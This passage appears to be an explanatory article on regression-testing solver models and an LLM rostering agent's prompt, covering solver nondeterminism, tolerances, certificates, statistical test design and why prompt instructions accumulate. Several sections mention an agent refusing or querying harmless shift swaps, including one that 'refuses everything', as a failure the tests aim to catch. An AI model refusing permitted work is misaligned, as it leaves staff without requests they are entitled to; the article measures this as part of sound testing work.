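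A stored roster may lack values for variables that the ward added later, such as w[i,k], which records whether nurse i works on weekend k. A program can usually calculate these from the shifts. Where it can't, the ward can follow Luo and colleagues and hold the stored values fixed, replace the objective with a constant, and let the solver look for any values of the remaining variables that satisfy every rule. This requires running the solver, but usually on a small problem.

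Amal's roster tests only one of the rest rule's 580 inequalities. A program can generate a forbidden pair of shifts for each of the others. Testing these would show whether the rule skips the last pair of days.

### Tests that need a solve

Stored rosters can't show whether the model now allows a bad roster that nobody has stored, so the ward also keeps the data and lowest cost for several past months and solves those months again with the changed model. In the five-roster example, the lowest cost with both rules is 106, for roster D. If the data and the objective haven't changed, a lower cost means a rule has become weaker or disappeared, and a higher cost means something has become stricter. The ward can rule out a higher cost without solving again by checking that D is still feasible and still costs 106.

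August serves as an infeasible test case because two staffing rules clashed with the rest rule that month, so no roster should exist. If the solver now returns a roster for August, at least one of those rules is missing or too weak.

The ward can also switch off each rule in turn and solve each stored month again. The lowest cost can only stay the same or fall. If it stays the same in every month, the cost tests wouldn't detect that the rule was missing, though the rule may still be correct. The ward then needs a stored bad roster that breaks the rule, or a month in which the rule affects the cost.

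A model that lacks a constraint often still has the correct optimal value, so checking that value alone can miss the error. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) introduced one error at a time into 326 correct models of short word problems. When they deleted a constraint, 42% of the altered models still had the correct optimal value. Luo and colleagues describe a routing model that lacks the rule against vehicles driving in loops that never visit the depot. The model's optimal value is still correct on their test data, but testing the model against a stored plan that contains such a loop exposes the omission.

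### Why one model can return different rosters

A solver can return a different roster from the same rules and data. Gurobi guarantees identical results only when the model, settings, computer and software version are all the same. Changing the order of the constraints can also change the result. A Python program that stores nurses in a set, which has no fixed order, can therefore build a slightly different model on each run. Gurobi prints a fingerprint of each model, which the ward can compare between runs.

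Solvers use random numbers to choose between equally promising steps, and the seed determines those numbers. Gurobi keeps the seed fixed unless the user changes it, and the *List of options* for HiGHS, a free solver, gives a default seed of 0. By default, HiGHS also chooses the number of threads (parallel strands of computation), so the ward should set this number itself. In *Is Barrier method deterministic for multiple threads?*, a user reported that a solve took about 100 iterations with one number of threads and 120 with another. Gurobi's staff replied that changing the number of threads may change the solution path.

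Time limits also make runs less repeatable, because a busy computer gets less done in ten minutes. Gurobi can limit the amount of work instead, which doesn't depend on the clock. IBM also warns about time limits for its solver, CPLEX, and adds that a different chip, operating system or compiler can change the results.

Many of these differences are harmless. If two nurses have the same pay, skills and availability, swapping their whole schedules produces a different roster with the same cost. IBM notes that in such cases the optimal objective value stays the same and only the values of the variables can change. A test that requires one exact roster would fail on these harmless differences, so the ward's tests should check the roster's cost and whether it follows the rules.

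### When the solver runs out of time

Solving time can vary enormously between runs of the same problem. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran the solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 standard problems, changing only the random seed and the order of the variables and constraints. Many problems behaved much the same every time, but one that usually took well under a minute reached the four-hour limit in 11 runs. SCIP found a proven optimum for another problem, listed as unsolved, in only two runs, one taking 123 seconds and the other almost three hours.

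A test with a time limit can therefore pass or fail by luck. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) reports results for one model run with five random seeds. Each run solved between 385 and 390 problems, but only 376 were solved in every run and 400 in at least one, so the outcome for 24 problems depended on the seed. If the ward's roster takes an hour to solve instead of a minute after a new rule is added, the ward should try several seeds, with and without the rule, before blaming the rule.

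An unfinished run can still be informative. The solver reports the cost of the best roster it has found and a lower bound, a cost that no feasible roster can beat. The optimality gap is the difference between the two, usually as a percentage of the best cost. For a stored month with a known minimum of 106, the ward can read the result as follows:

| Best cost found | Lower bound | Gap | Conclusion |
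|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 104 | 5.5% | Consistent with 106, but doesn't confirm it |
| 102 | 98 | 3.9% | Fails, because no roster should cost less than 106 |
| 112 | 108 | 3.6% | Fails, because a roster costing 106 should exist |

### How rounding can switch off a rule

Most solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to accept tiny violations of constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, its solver by default lets a constraint be broken by up to 0.000001 and accepts a variable's value as whole if it is within 0.00001 of an integer. These tolerances can't let a forbidden pair of shifts past the original rest rule, because such a pair makes the left side 2, far above the limit of 1.

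A very large constant can turn a tiny error into a real one. Suppose the ward lets the solver convert a night shift into on-call duty from home, for a fee of €100, and allows an early shift afterwards. The variable z[i,t] is 1 if nurse i's night on day t is on call and 0 if not. An analyst writes:

x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1 + 1,000,000 × z[i,t]

This is a big-M constraint, in which a large number M is meant to switch the rule off when z is 1. But the solver accepts a z of 0.000001 as 0, and that is enough to raise the right side to 2 and allow both shifts. The nurse then works a full night followed by an early shift, and the ward pays a hundredth of a cent instead of €100. Gurobi says its solver doesn't deliberately search for slightly infeasible solutions, but minimising cost favours the smallest z that permits both shifts.

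Testing the stored March roster wouldn't reveal this. With z at exactly 0, the right side is 1, so the roster breaks the rule and the test passes. To catch the error, the ward has to round every yes-or-no variable in the solver's own result to 0 or 1 and check the rules again.

The fix is to make M as small as possible. Here M can be 1, so the constraint allows both shifts only when z is almost exactly 1. Gurobi also recommends indicator constraints, which directly enforce a rule when a variable is 0, although they often take longer to solve. Tightening the tolerance for whole numbers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

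Tolerances also affect planted infeasible cases. Gurobi gives the example of a variable that must be at most 0 and at least 0.0000000001. The model is infeasible in exact arithmetic, but the solver may treat it as feasible. August is a safer test because its rules conflict by a whole shift.

### Checking the solver's answer independently

The program that checks finished rosters should be written separately from the model. It could calculate the hours between each nurse's shifts from their start and end times instead of copying the rest inequality. It would then also catch an error in how the analyst translated the ward's rule into an inequality.

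Such a program can confirm that a roster is feasible, but it can't confirm that no cheaper roster exists or that August has no feasible roster. A solver can support those claims with a certificate, a proof that another program can check. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) proposed a certificate format called VIPR in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*. A VIPR certificate lists statements that a checker can verify in order. According to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023), VIPR allows only three kinds of step: adding constraints together, splitting a problem into cases, and rounding down a limit when everything else in the constraint is a whole number.

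For August, the sum of the two staffing rules contradicts the rest rule. Anyone can check this without trusting the solver or knowing how it found the conflict.

Ordinary solvers can't produce such proofs, because their calculations contain rounding errors. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that solves linear models with whole-number variables exactly and can write a VIPR certificate. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and Wu, 2023) presents an independent checker that translates a certificate into a logical formula and passes it to a different type of solver. However, *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which an exact solver was 8.1 times slower than its ordinary counterpart, so the ward could reserve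 exact solving for a few stored months.

### Testing the tests

Software developers check their tests by mutation testing, which means putting a small error into a working program and seeing whether any test fails. The ward could do the same to its solver model by changing the limit in the rest rule from 1 to 2, or by leaving out the last pair of days. If every test still passes, the ward needs another stored roster.

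Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, automated this at IBM. Their framework takes a plain-language description of the problem. Separate language-model agents then define the form of a solution, write tests, build an optimization model and introduce an error into one of its constraints. On about 100 word problems, the tests detected 76% of the errors when every agent used OpenAI's o1-preview, and 69% when the older GPT-4o built the optimization models. The tests missed the rest even though the problems were much simpler than a hospital roster.

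The researchers also tried the tests on nine solver models from outside the o1-preview workflow. Both incorrect models failed, but so did two of the seven correct ones. Two incorrect models are too few to estimate how often an incorrect model would pass. Language models wrote both the tests and the solver models from the same description, so a shared misreading could let an incorrect model through. The framework regenerates both until the model passes, which may make this more likely.

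Li and Hai tested models for mathematical properties that every correct model must have. For example, adding capacity must never make the best result worse. The tests raised no false alarms on the 326 correct models. With a separate statement of the constraints to compare against, they caught 43% of deleted constraints, including all 270 for which a planted infeasible case was available. Without that statement, the tests caught none, because a model with a constraint deleted is still internally consistent.

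Before March, the ward's model had no rest rule, but nothing in it was inconsistent. A language model can compare a solver model with a written description fairly well. In Li and Hai's trial, the majority verdict of five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93% of the introduced errors and wrongly rejected 12% of the correct models. But a language model can't reliably find a rule that is missing from both the solver model and the description.

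The ward still has not written down that a late shift followed by an early one leaves only eight hours of rest. Rosters with this pair of shifts pass every test, and the ward may have stored some of them as examples of good rosters. If it later requires 11 hours of rest, the tests that use those examples will fail, and someone will have to decide whether the new rule is too strict or the old rosters were never good.

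## Testing a changed prompt against past failures

Checking Amal's March roster always shows the same breach of the rest rule, but the agent can answer Ben's request differently each time. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent approved such swaps 70% of the time under the old prompt, so it would have refused or queried 30% of them without any patch. If the ward adds its sentence, resubmits Ben's request once and gets a refusal, that is only weak evidence that the new sentence works.

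Operators can make the choice of tokens less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same reply. In practice the output can still vary, as Ma, Yang and Kästner note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023). Rerunning a past failure once therefore shows only one possible reply, and the ward needs many reruns to estimate how often the failure still happens.

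### What a clean result rules out

If the agent fails a test with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the ward submits a bad swap 100 times and the agent never approves it. A failure rate of 2.95% would still produce this result 5% of the time, because 0.9705¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the ward can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This limit is approximately 3/n. After 20 runs without a failure, the exact limit is 14%.

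That may be good enough. The ward's target was at most one night-then-early pair per thousand approved swaps. The ward gets 1,000 requests a year, and about 10 of them are bad. The agent approves roughly 940 of the others, so it could approve about 9% of the bad ones and still meet the target. It takes 31 clean runs to rule out a higher rate.

But those 31 runs have to resemble the bad swaps that nurses actually request. Submitting Ben's request 31 times measures the failure rate only for that request. The agent might refuse it every time and still approve a swap that the ward's sentence doesn't clearly cover, such as one in which a nurse with a Tuesday early shift takes over a colleague's Monday night. Once a few repeats have shown how much the answers vary, the ward will usually learn more from testing new cases than from repeating old ones.

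### Suites that fail when nothing is wrong

Software teams usually require every test to pass before a release. If an agent passes each of 50 tests 98% of the time, independently, it passes all 50 only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). This rule would therefore block nearly two thirds of releases even if no edit did any harm. To pass all 50 tests 95% of the time, the agent would have to pass each one about 99.9% of the time.

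Teams can rerun each failed test once and accept a pass on the second attempt. This raises the chance that the whole suite passes from 36% to 98%, but it also hides real regressions, because a test whose pass rate has dropped to 70% still passes 91% of the time.

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes three verdicts for an agent's tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. A new version has regressed if its pass rate is lower than the old version's by more than a chosen margin, and the verdict stays inconclusive until there are enough runs to tell. He estimates that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure matches the standard formula if the old pass rate is known to be exactly 90%. If the ward has to estimate the old rate too, it needs about 210 runs of each version.

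Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, and at that price each check costs $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost about three cents per run ($227 for 7,605 runs), so the cost depends heavily on the agent.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs, because the tester updates the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the ward wants to know whether the agent approves bad swaps 2% or 10% of the time. It starts with a score of 1. Each correct refusal multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each bad approval multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. The ward accepts the patch if the score reaches 19 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of accepting a patch with the 10% rate at about 5%, and likewise the chance of rejecting one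 with the 2% rate. Thirty-five correct refusals in a row are enough to accept the patch, and two bad approvals in the first five runs are enough to reject it.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. He also reports that comparing summaries of the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used, detected 86% of regressions in a setting where pass/fail results detected none. However, he was testing his own tool, and a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a regression, since the ward's patch is supposed to change what the agent does.

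### Why side effects are harder to detect than repairs

To compare two pass rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent cases per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371 and the denominator is 0.03² = 0.0009. The test therefore needs about 2,940 cases for each version, or 5,880 runs in total. Anthropic's 3% drop in Claude Code was this small, if it meant percentage points.

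If the patch cuts the ward's bad approvals from 70% to 2%, as intended, ten runs of each prompt version will usually reveal the improvement. The hypothetical side effect is much smaller, a rise from 3% to 5% in harmless swaps refused or queried, so detecting it would take about 1,500 cases per version. That is more requests than the ward receives in a year.

Pairing makes small changes easier to detect. The ward runs the same cases with both prompts and looks at those whose results differ. Let b be the share that pass only with the old prompt, and c the share that pass only with the new one. The fall in the pass rate is b − c, and the required number of cases is

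n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Cases that give the same result with both prompts add no noise to the comparison. The table shows three ways a pass rate can fall from 80% to 77%.

| Pass only with the old prompt | Pass only with the new prompt | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,940 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 3% | 0% | 250 |

In the top row, the two results for each case are unrelated, so pairing them doesn't help. In the bottom row, the edit breaks some cases and fixes none. Real edits probably fall between these two extremes. If an agent's results vary a lot between runs, many cases will differ by chance even when the prompts are identical. Averaging several runs of each case reduces this noise.

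With only 40 stored cases, the ward can usually detect only large changes. If an edit has no real effect but five cases change outcome, there is still a 6% chance that all five break or all five improve.

### Errors in the grading

Many replies to Ben's request are acceptable. The agent can refuse, suggest another day or refer him to the manager. A program that searched the reply for the word "approve" would wrongly count "I can't approve this" as an approval.

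*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that programs grading text answers handle equivalent expressions, redundant words and negation. It also advises designing tasks so that an agent can't pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.

For swaps, the ward can avoid most of this by checking the roster. If the roster after a run gives Ben both a Monday night shift and a Tuesday early shift, the test fails, whatever the agent wrote. But the roster doesn't show whether the agent gave the right reason or asked pointless questions. Checking that means reading the replies, and with a few thousand runs, another language model will probably have to do it.

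Such graders are more reliable on some tasks than on others. Suppose a grader were as accurate on the ward's replies as the one in Li and Hai's trial, which caught 93% of errors and wrongly rejected 12% of correct models. If the agent failed in 2% of runs, the grader would report failures in 0.02 × 0.93 + 0.98 × 0.12 ≈ 13.6% of runs, and about 86% of those reports would be false alarms.

Grading errors also make it harder to compare prompts. With these error rates, a real fall from 80% to 77% would appear as a fall from 71.8% to 69.4%, and detecting it would take about 5,500 cases per version instead of 2,940. The ward can grade a sample of replies by hand to estimate the grader's error rates and correct the average, but it still needs the extra cases. It should also use the same grader for both prompts and hide from the grader which prompt produced each reply.

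### Judging groups of similar cases

A single failed case may be noise, and an overall pass rate can hide serious damage. Ma and colleagues argued in 2023 that teams should judge regressions on slices, or groups of similar cases. A slice fails if its pass rate drops by more than a set threshold.

The evidence comes from a study of five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, all long obsolete. With four different prompts, the models classified 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the software site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers treated each pair of models as a possible update. On average, 10.9% of classifications went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% broke at least one classification that had been right. A rule that no stored case may break would have blocked those updates.

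Overall accuracy was also a poor guide. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study. In the GitHub data, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the regressions. Some of the updated models may have become more likely to answer "non-toxic". This shift might not show in overall accuracy, because fewer errors on non-toxic discussions would partly offset the new errors on toxic ones.

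Repeating a test before an update didn't reliably show which cases were at risk of regressing. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model had given the same passing answer in all 20 runs before the update.

On the ward, one slice could contain night-then-early swaps. Another could contain harmless swaps that involve a night shift, where side effects are most likely, and a third could contain swaps that only one nurse has agreed to. But smaller slices give noisier results, and more slices give more false alarms. If each of 12 slices has a 5% chance of failing by luck, at least one will fail 46% of the time.

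### CASPER

Ma and colleagues used existing labels to define their slices, such as whether a toxic comment was about politics. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of slices. They tested their method on the coding agent mini-swe-agent, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 projects.

CASPER first runs all 500 tasks with the old version of the agent. It calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour from the logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edited the same file. An evolutionary search then groups the tasks into slices. It starts with random groupings, recombines and alters them, and keeps those that score best on three criteria. Tasks in a slice should have the same result, the agent should have behaved similarly on them, and its behaviour should differ between slices. Each slice had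 between 5 and 19 tasks.

After a change, CASPER runs only one to four tasks from each slice. A classifier trained on other changes predicts whether each slice has regressed, improved or stayed the same, and the tool ranks the slices so that developers can look at the likely regressions first. With 60 slices, this takes 60 to 240 runs instead of 500.

The researchers tried it on two edits that the agent's developers had made to its prompt. One revised the instructions for submitting finished work, and the other replaced a text format for commands with explicit tool calls.

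| | Submission instructions | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved before | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Tasks solved after | 50.6% | 62.4% |
| Slices that regressed | 28 of 52 | 12 of 60 |
| Regressed slices that the classifier found | 88% | 75% |
| Flagged slices that had really regressed | 79% | 85% |

With the tool-call edit, the agent solved 123 more tasks overall but did worse on a fifth of the slices. The drop from 282 to 253 solved tasks after the other edit could be due to chance. If the two results came from separate sets of 500 tasks, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so it would be more precise to count how many went from solved to unsolved and how many went the other way.

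Muse and colleagues also compared CASPER's ranking with a random order. CASPER's ranking scored 27% to 49% higher for the two prompt edits on a measure of how early the regressed slices appear. These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because the researchers reported the best of 12 variants for each edit.

Their definition of a regression is also very sensitive, because any rise in a slice's failure rate counts, even if it comes from one new failure. In most slices, the old version had either passed every task or failed every task, and a slice where it had passed every task could only stay the same or get worse. Some of the 12 regressed slices might therefore have appeared even if nobody had edited the prompt. Running the unchanged agent again would show how many to expect.

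The ward doesn't have 500 stored cases, and it would need its own measures of behaviour. It can probably sort 40 swaps into slices by hand in an afternoon. Larger teams can also choose tests without running the agent. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 selection strategies on ten sets of agent tests. Most of the strategies use information such as task descriptions.

### Testing rules in pairs

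Removing one line at a time can miss two lines that have the same effect, because removing either one alone changes nothing visible. It also can't show which other line a harmful line interacts with. To detect both cases, the ward would also have to remove lines in pairs.

A prompt with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the work:

| Rules in the prompt | Versions to test, removing one rule at a time | Versions to test, also removing every pair |
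|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 |
| 40 | 41 | 821 |

Running each of 50 cases ten times takes 500 runs per version of the prompt. For a prompt with 20 rules, testing the full prompt and every version with one rule removed takes 10,500 runs. Adding every version with two rules removed brings the total to 105,500 runs, which cost about $3,200 at three cents a run and more than $500,000 at $5 a run.

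The results would also be noisier. Measuring an interaction means comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many runs per version as measuring one difference of the same size. If the ward tests all 190 pairs with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect nine or ten false alarms. Testing pairs would still leave combinations of three or more untested.

Testing only pairs of rules that can apply to the same request is more practical. One obvious pair is the ward's ban on an early shift after a night shift and its instruction to approve any request that fills an empty shift, because both can apply when a colleague is sick. But somebody has to judge which rules are related, and that person would miss interactions they didn't expect.

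### How many teams test their prompts

Most published counts cover open-source projects, and they suggest that few tests involve prompts. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, and found prompts in around 1% of the test functions. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which behave predictably.

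That figure is a share of tests rather than teams, and the study looked at unit tests, which check small parts of a program. Some teams may evaluate their prompts elsewhere. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at 157 popular agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, and evaluations, benchmarks or similar material in 49.7%. Neither count includes companies' private tests, and a project can contain an evaluation that nobody runs when the prompt changes, so the share of teams that routinely test their prompt edits is still unknown.

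Having many tests doesn't guarantee that they catch many faults. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) planted faults in the code that connects well-known agents, such as Aider, to their language models. On average, the projects' existing tests, including Aider's 489, missed about two thirds of the faults. The faults were in ordinary code, so the result doesn't measure how well the tests would catch a bad prompt edit.

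### A procedure for the ward

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability under change as a risk in its own right, alongside errors and privacy breaches, because a system can pass its tests and later get worse. He suggests fixed sets of test questions and a running record of the results. For the ward, a workable routine might be:

1. Freeze the suite. Each case should include the request and the nurses' weeks as they stood at the time. If the agent looks up today's roster, Ben's old request no longer tests anything.
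2. Give every prohibition a legitimate neighbour. Next to Ben's swap, the ward stores one that leaves him with a Monday night and a Wednesday early shift, which the agent should approve. An agent that refuses everything would pass a suite of bad swaps.
3. Set thresholds for each slice before looking at the results. Bad approvals should have a stricter limit than unnecessary questions.
4. Run the old and new prompts on the same cases, several times each, and compare the results case by case. Run the old prompt against itself as well, to see how many cases change by chance.
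5. Remove the new line and check that the failure comes back. If it doesn't, something else has changed, and the line may not be needed.
6. Keep some cases out of sight while choosing the wording. If the ward tries ten sentences and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck.
7. Release the change gradually.

The last step needs adapting for a small operation. A large company can give a new prompt to 1% of its users and learn something within hours. If the ward used the new prompt for a tenth of its requests, that would be about eight requests in a month, with only about an 8% chance that at least one was a bad swap.

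The ward could instead replay last year's 1,000 requests with both prompts, without letting the agent change the real roster, and have a manager read only the cases where the decisions differ. With the invented figures, the decisions would differ on 20 to 76 of the harmless swaps, depending on how often the two prompts fail on the same requests. A manager could read those in a morning, without relying on an automatic grader.

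## Why rules pile up and are rarely deleted

The ward needed only a few minutes to write its sentence about night shifts. Suppose a new manager finds the sentence two years later while trying to shorten the agent's prompt. She can see what it forbids but not why someone wrote it. Deleting it will bring a failure back if it still prevents one, and keeping it does no harm that she can see. So she leaves it in, and her successor will probably do the same.

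*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) models this behaviour mathematically and tests the model on coding agents' context files. It calls the behaviour catastrophic remembering, named after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites what it learned earlier when it learns a new task.

### What it takes to delete a rule safely

In the model, adding an instruction always takes little effort, but deleting one takes a lot because instructions can overlap, and tests that remove one line at a time can miss the overlap. Chakrabarti argues that a maintainer would have to test every possible subset of the instructions to find out which ones a prompt needs. A prompt with |D| instructions has 2^|D| subsets, which is 1,048,576 for 20 instructions. A maintainer who knows why somebody added an instruction only needs to check whether that reason still applies.

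The exponential figure is a worst case for finding the shortest prompt that works as well as the full one. A manager who only wants a shorter prompt can delete one sentence at a time, run the tests after each deletion, and restore the sentence if the results get worse. Twenty rounds would remove much of the surplus, though the result might not be the shortest prompt. Chakrabarti removed instructions one at a time to find the unnecessary ones in his reference prompts.

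Rare cases are a more serious obstacle. Only 1% of the ward's requests are bad swaps, so a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), which would make the sentence look useless. Someone who knew about Ben's swap would instead test the sentence on requests like his.

### The growth formula

Chakrabarti measures an instruction's age, a, in commits, which are saved edits to the file. Let h(a) be the chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age a, given that it has lasted that long. In the model,

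h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a),

where ρ(a) is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. He assumes that reasons fade at a steady rate, so that ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Fitting this to real files gives b = 0.222, which means that the chance of recovering a reason halves about every three commits. The fitted value of s is 0.072. These two numbers give the following pattern:

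| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of instructions still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 74.8% |

The chance of deletion falls so quickly that the share in the last column never drops below 74.5%. Chakrabarti calls this limit S∞. The expected size of the prompt is then

E|D_t| = A · S∞ · t + O(1).

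Here |D_t| is the number of instructions after t commits, E is the expected value, and A is the average number of instructions each commit adds. The O(1) term stays below a fixed limit however large t becomes, and covers recent instructions that somebody will later delete.

Suppose the ward adds two sentences each time it edits its prompt. After 50 edits it has added 100 sentences, and it will never delete 74.5 of them (2 × 0.745 × 50). About 2.4 of the others have not been deleted yet, so the prompt contains about 77 sentences. The prompt grows without limit as the edits continue, and contains about 151 sentences after 100 edits.

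If each sentence had a constant 3% chance of deletion per edit, it would last 33 edits on average, and the prompt would level off at about 67 sentences. The prompt can therefore grow without limit only if the chance of deletion falls almost to zero for old instructions.

### Growth and rewrites in real files

The fitted numbers come from 1,867 public GitHub repositories. Chakrabarti split their context files into individual instructions and tracked 247,694 of them from the commit that added each one until it disappeared or the record ended.

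The number of instructions in a file rose by as much as 226% on average over the file's life. The median file grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files account for much of that average. Among repositories with more than one version of a file, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them.

Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of all removals. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 31% of rewrites left the file empty. The growth formula excludes rewrites, so the 74.5% is the share of instructions that nobody would delete individually, and many of them disappear in a rewrite.

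After a rewrite, files usually started growing again. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. The rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%, and ten commits later it was still 60.7% below its pre-rewrite size. The median file added fewer instructions per commit after the rewrite than before. It grew by about 12% of its pre-rewrite size in the ten commits after, compared with about 21% in the ten commits before. Chakrabarti reports that growth sped up from 2.8% to 4.8% per commit, but the later rate is a percentage of a much smaller file.

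Some of the regrowth restored instructions that a rewrite had removed. When maintainers added an instruction similar to one the file had previously contained, a rewrite had cut the earlier version 60% of the time. This suggests that some rewrites removed rules people still needed, or at least wanted.

### Whether forgetting is the cause

In these files, instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged, as we would expect if people forget the reasons for them. We would also expect this if maintainers quickly deleted the bad instructions and kept the good ones. In h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a), a fall in either ρ or s lowers h, so the decline in h alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

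Chakrabarti tested one version of this alternative, in which some instructions are more fragile than others from the start. In his main analysis, it fitted much worse than his own formula. In a second analysis the gap was modest, with scores of 0.54 and 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. He also found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people deleted them. Authors presumably remember better why they wrote an instruction, but they may also feel freer to delete their own text.

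The field data are correlational, so they can't settle the question. They also don't show that three quarters of all instructions are useless, because an instruction that nobody deletes may still be useful.

### An experiment with comments

To test the cause directly, Chakrabarti had language models maintain prompts. He started from IFEval, a set of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. For each task, he hid the original instructions but kept the checks. Each round, one model, the executor, wrote a response using the current prompt. A program checked two of the hidden constraints and returned a vague complaint for each failure, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". Another model, the maintainer, could then add or delete instructions in the prompt. The maintainer had no memory of earlier rounds.

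In one version of the experiment, the maintainer also attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure behind it, a guess at the hidden requirement, and the guesses already ruled out. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the software removed them before the executor saw the prompt. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the results were:

| | Average number of instructions | Size above the reference | Hidden constraints met |
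|---|---|---|---|
| Without comments | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| With comments | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

The reference prompts, which contained the original instructions, also averaged 2.2 instructions. In a related run they met 85.6% of the constraints, compared with 22.2% for an empty prompt. So the commented prompts had the right number of instructions, but the content was often wrong. In one of them, the maintainer had ruled out 6, 7, 10 and 15 as the required number of occurrences of the letter "e" and was trying 8.

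The 1.4% figure also applies only to Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak maintainer. In a shorter run without comments, Haiku's prompts ended at 1.7 times the reference size, and those of the much stronger Claude Opus 5 ended at 6.7 times. With comments, Opus's prompts were less than half as long, but still about 3.2 times the reference size.

The contents of the comments mattered. When maintainers saw comments from unrelated tasks, they kept their prompts just as short but met about 5 percentage points fewer constraints. Reading any explanation may make a maintainer readier to delete, but the deletions are safer if the explanation is relevant. Replacing the fixed fields with free-form notes gave up nearly all the reduction in size. For the ward's sentence about night shifts, a comment in Chakrabarti's style might record:

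- Failure: in April the agent approved a swap that gave Ben an early shift straight after a night shift.
- Guess: the agent approved it because the prompt had no rule about rest.
- Evidence against the guess: the agent approves a similar swap with the sentence in place.
- Already ruled out: the lookup tool returned an old roster.

The ward should keep this note out of the text the agent receives. When Chakrabarti also showed the comments to the executor, the prompts ended up longer but did not meet more constraints.

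### Pruning real context files

Chakrabarti also tried comments on 11 real context files that their owners had rewritten. One model reconstructed a reason for each instruction from the project's history up to the rewrite, and another used those reasons to prune the file. A coding model then attempted 37 tasks with each version, and two other models judged how often it followed the instructions the owners had kept.

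| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owners' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the owners' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The version pruned with comments did 6.7 percentage points better than the owners' rewrite, a difference Chakrabarti reports as a 17.7% improvement, but only 2.1 points better than the original file. He also kept only tasks on which the agent followed at least one instruction when given the original file. This favors that file, and perhaps the two versions pruned from it, over the rewrite.

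A single author did all of this work. The main experiment used one random seed and tasks with two or three hidden requirements, and each round brought feedback. A hospital has more rules than that, and some apply only once a year. Chakrabarti also excludes system prompts from his conclusions, and the ward's rules are in a system prompt. The experiment is good evidence that recording reasons can stop a prompt from growing, but weak evidence about how much doing so would help the ward.

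### Evidence from other studies

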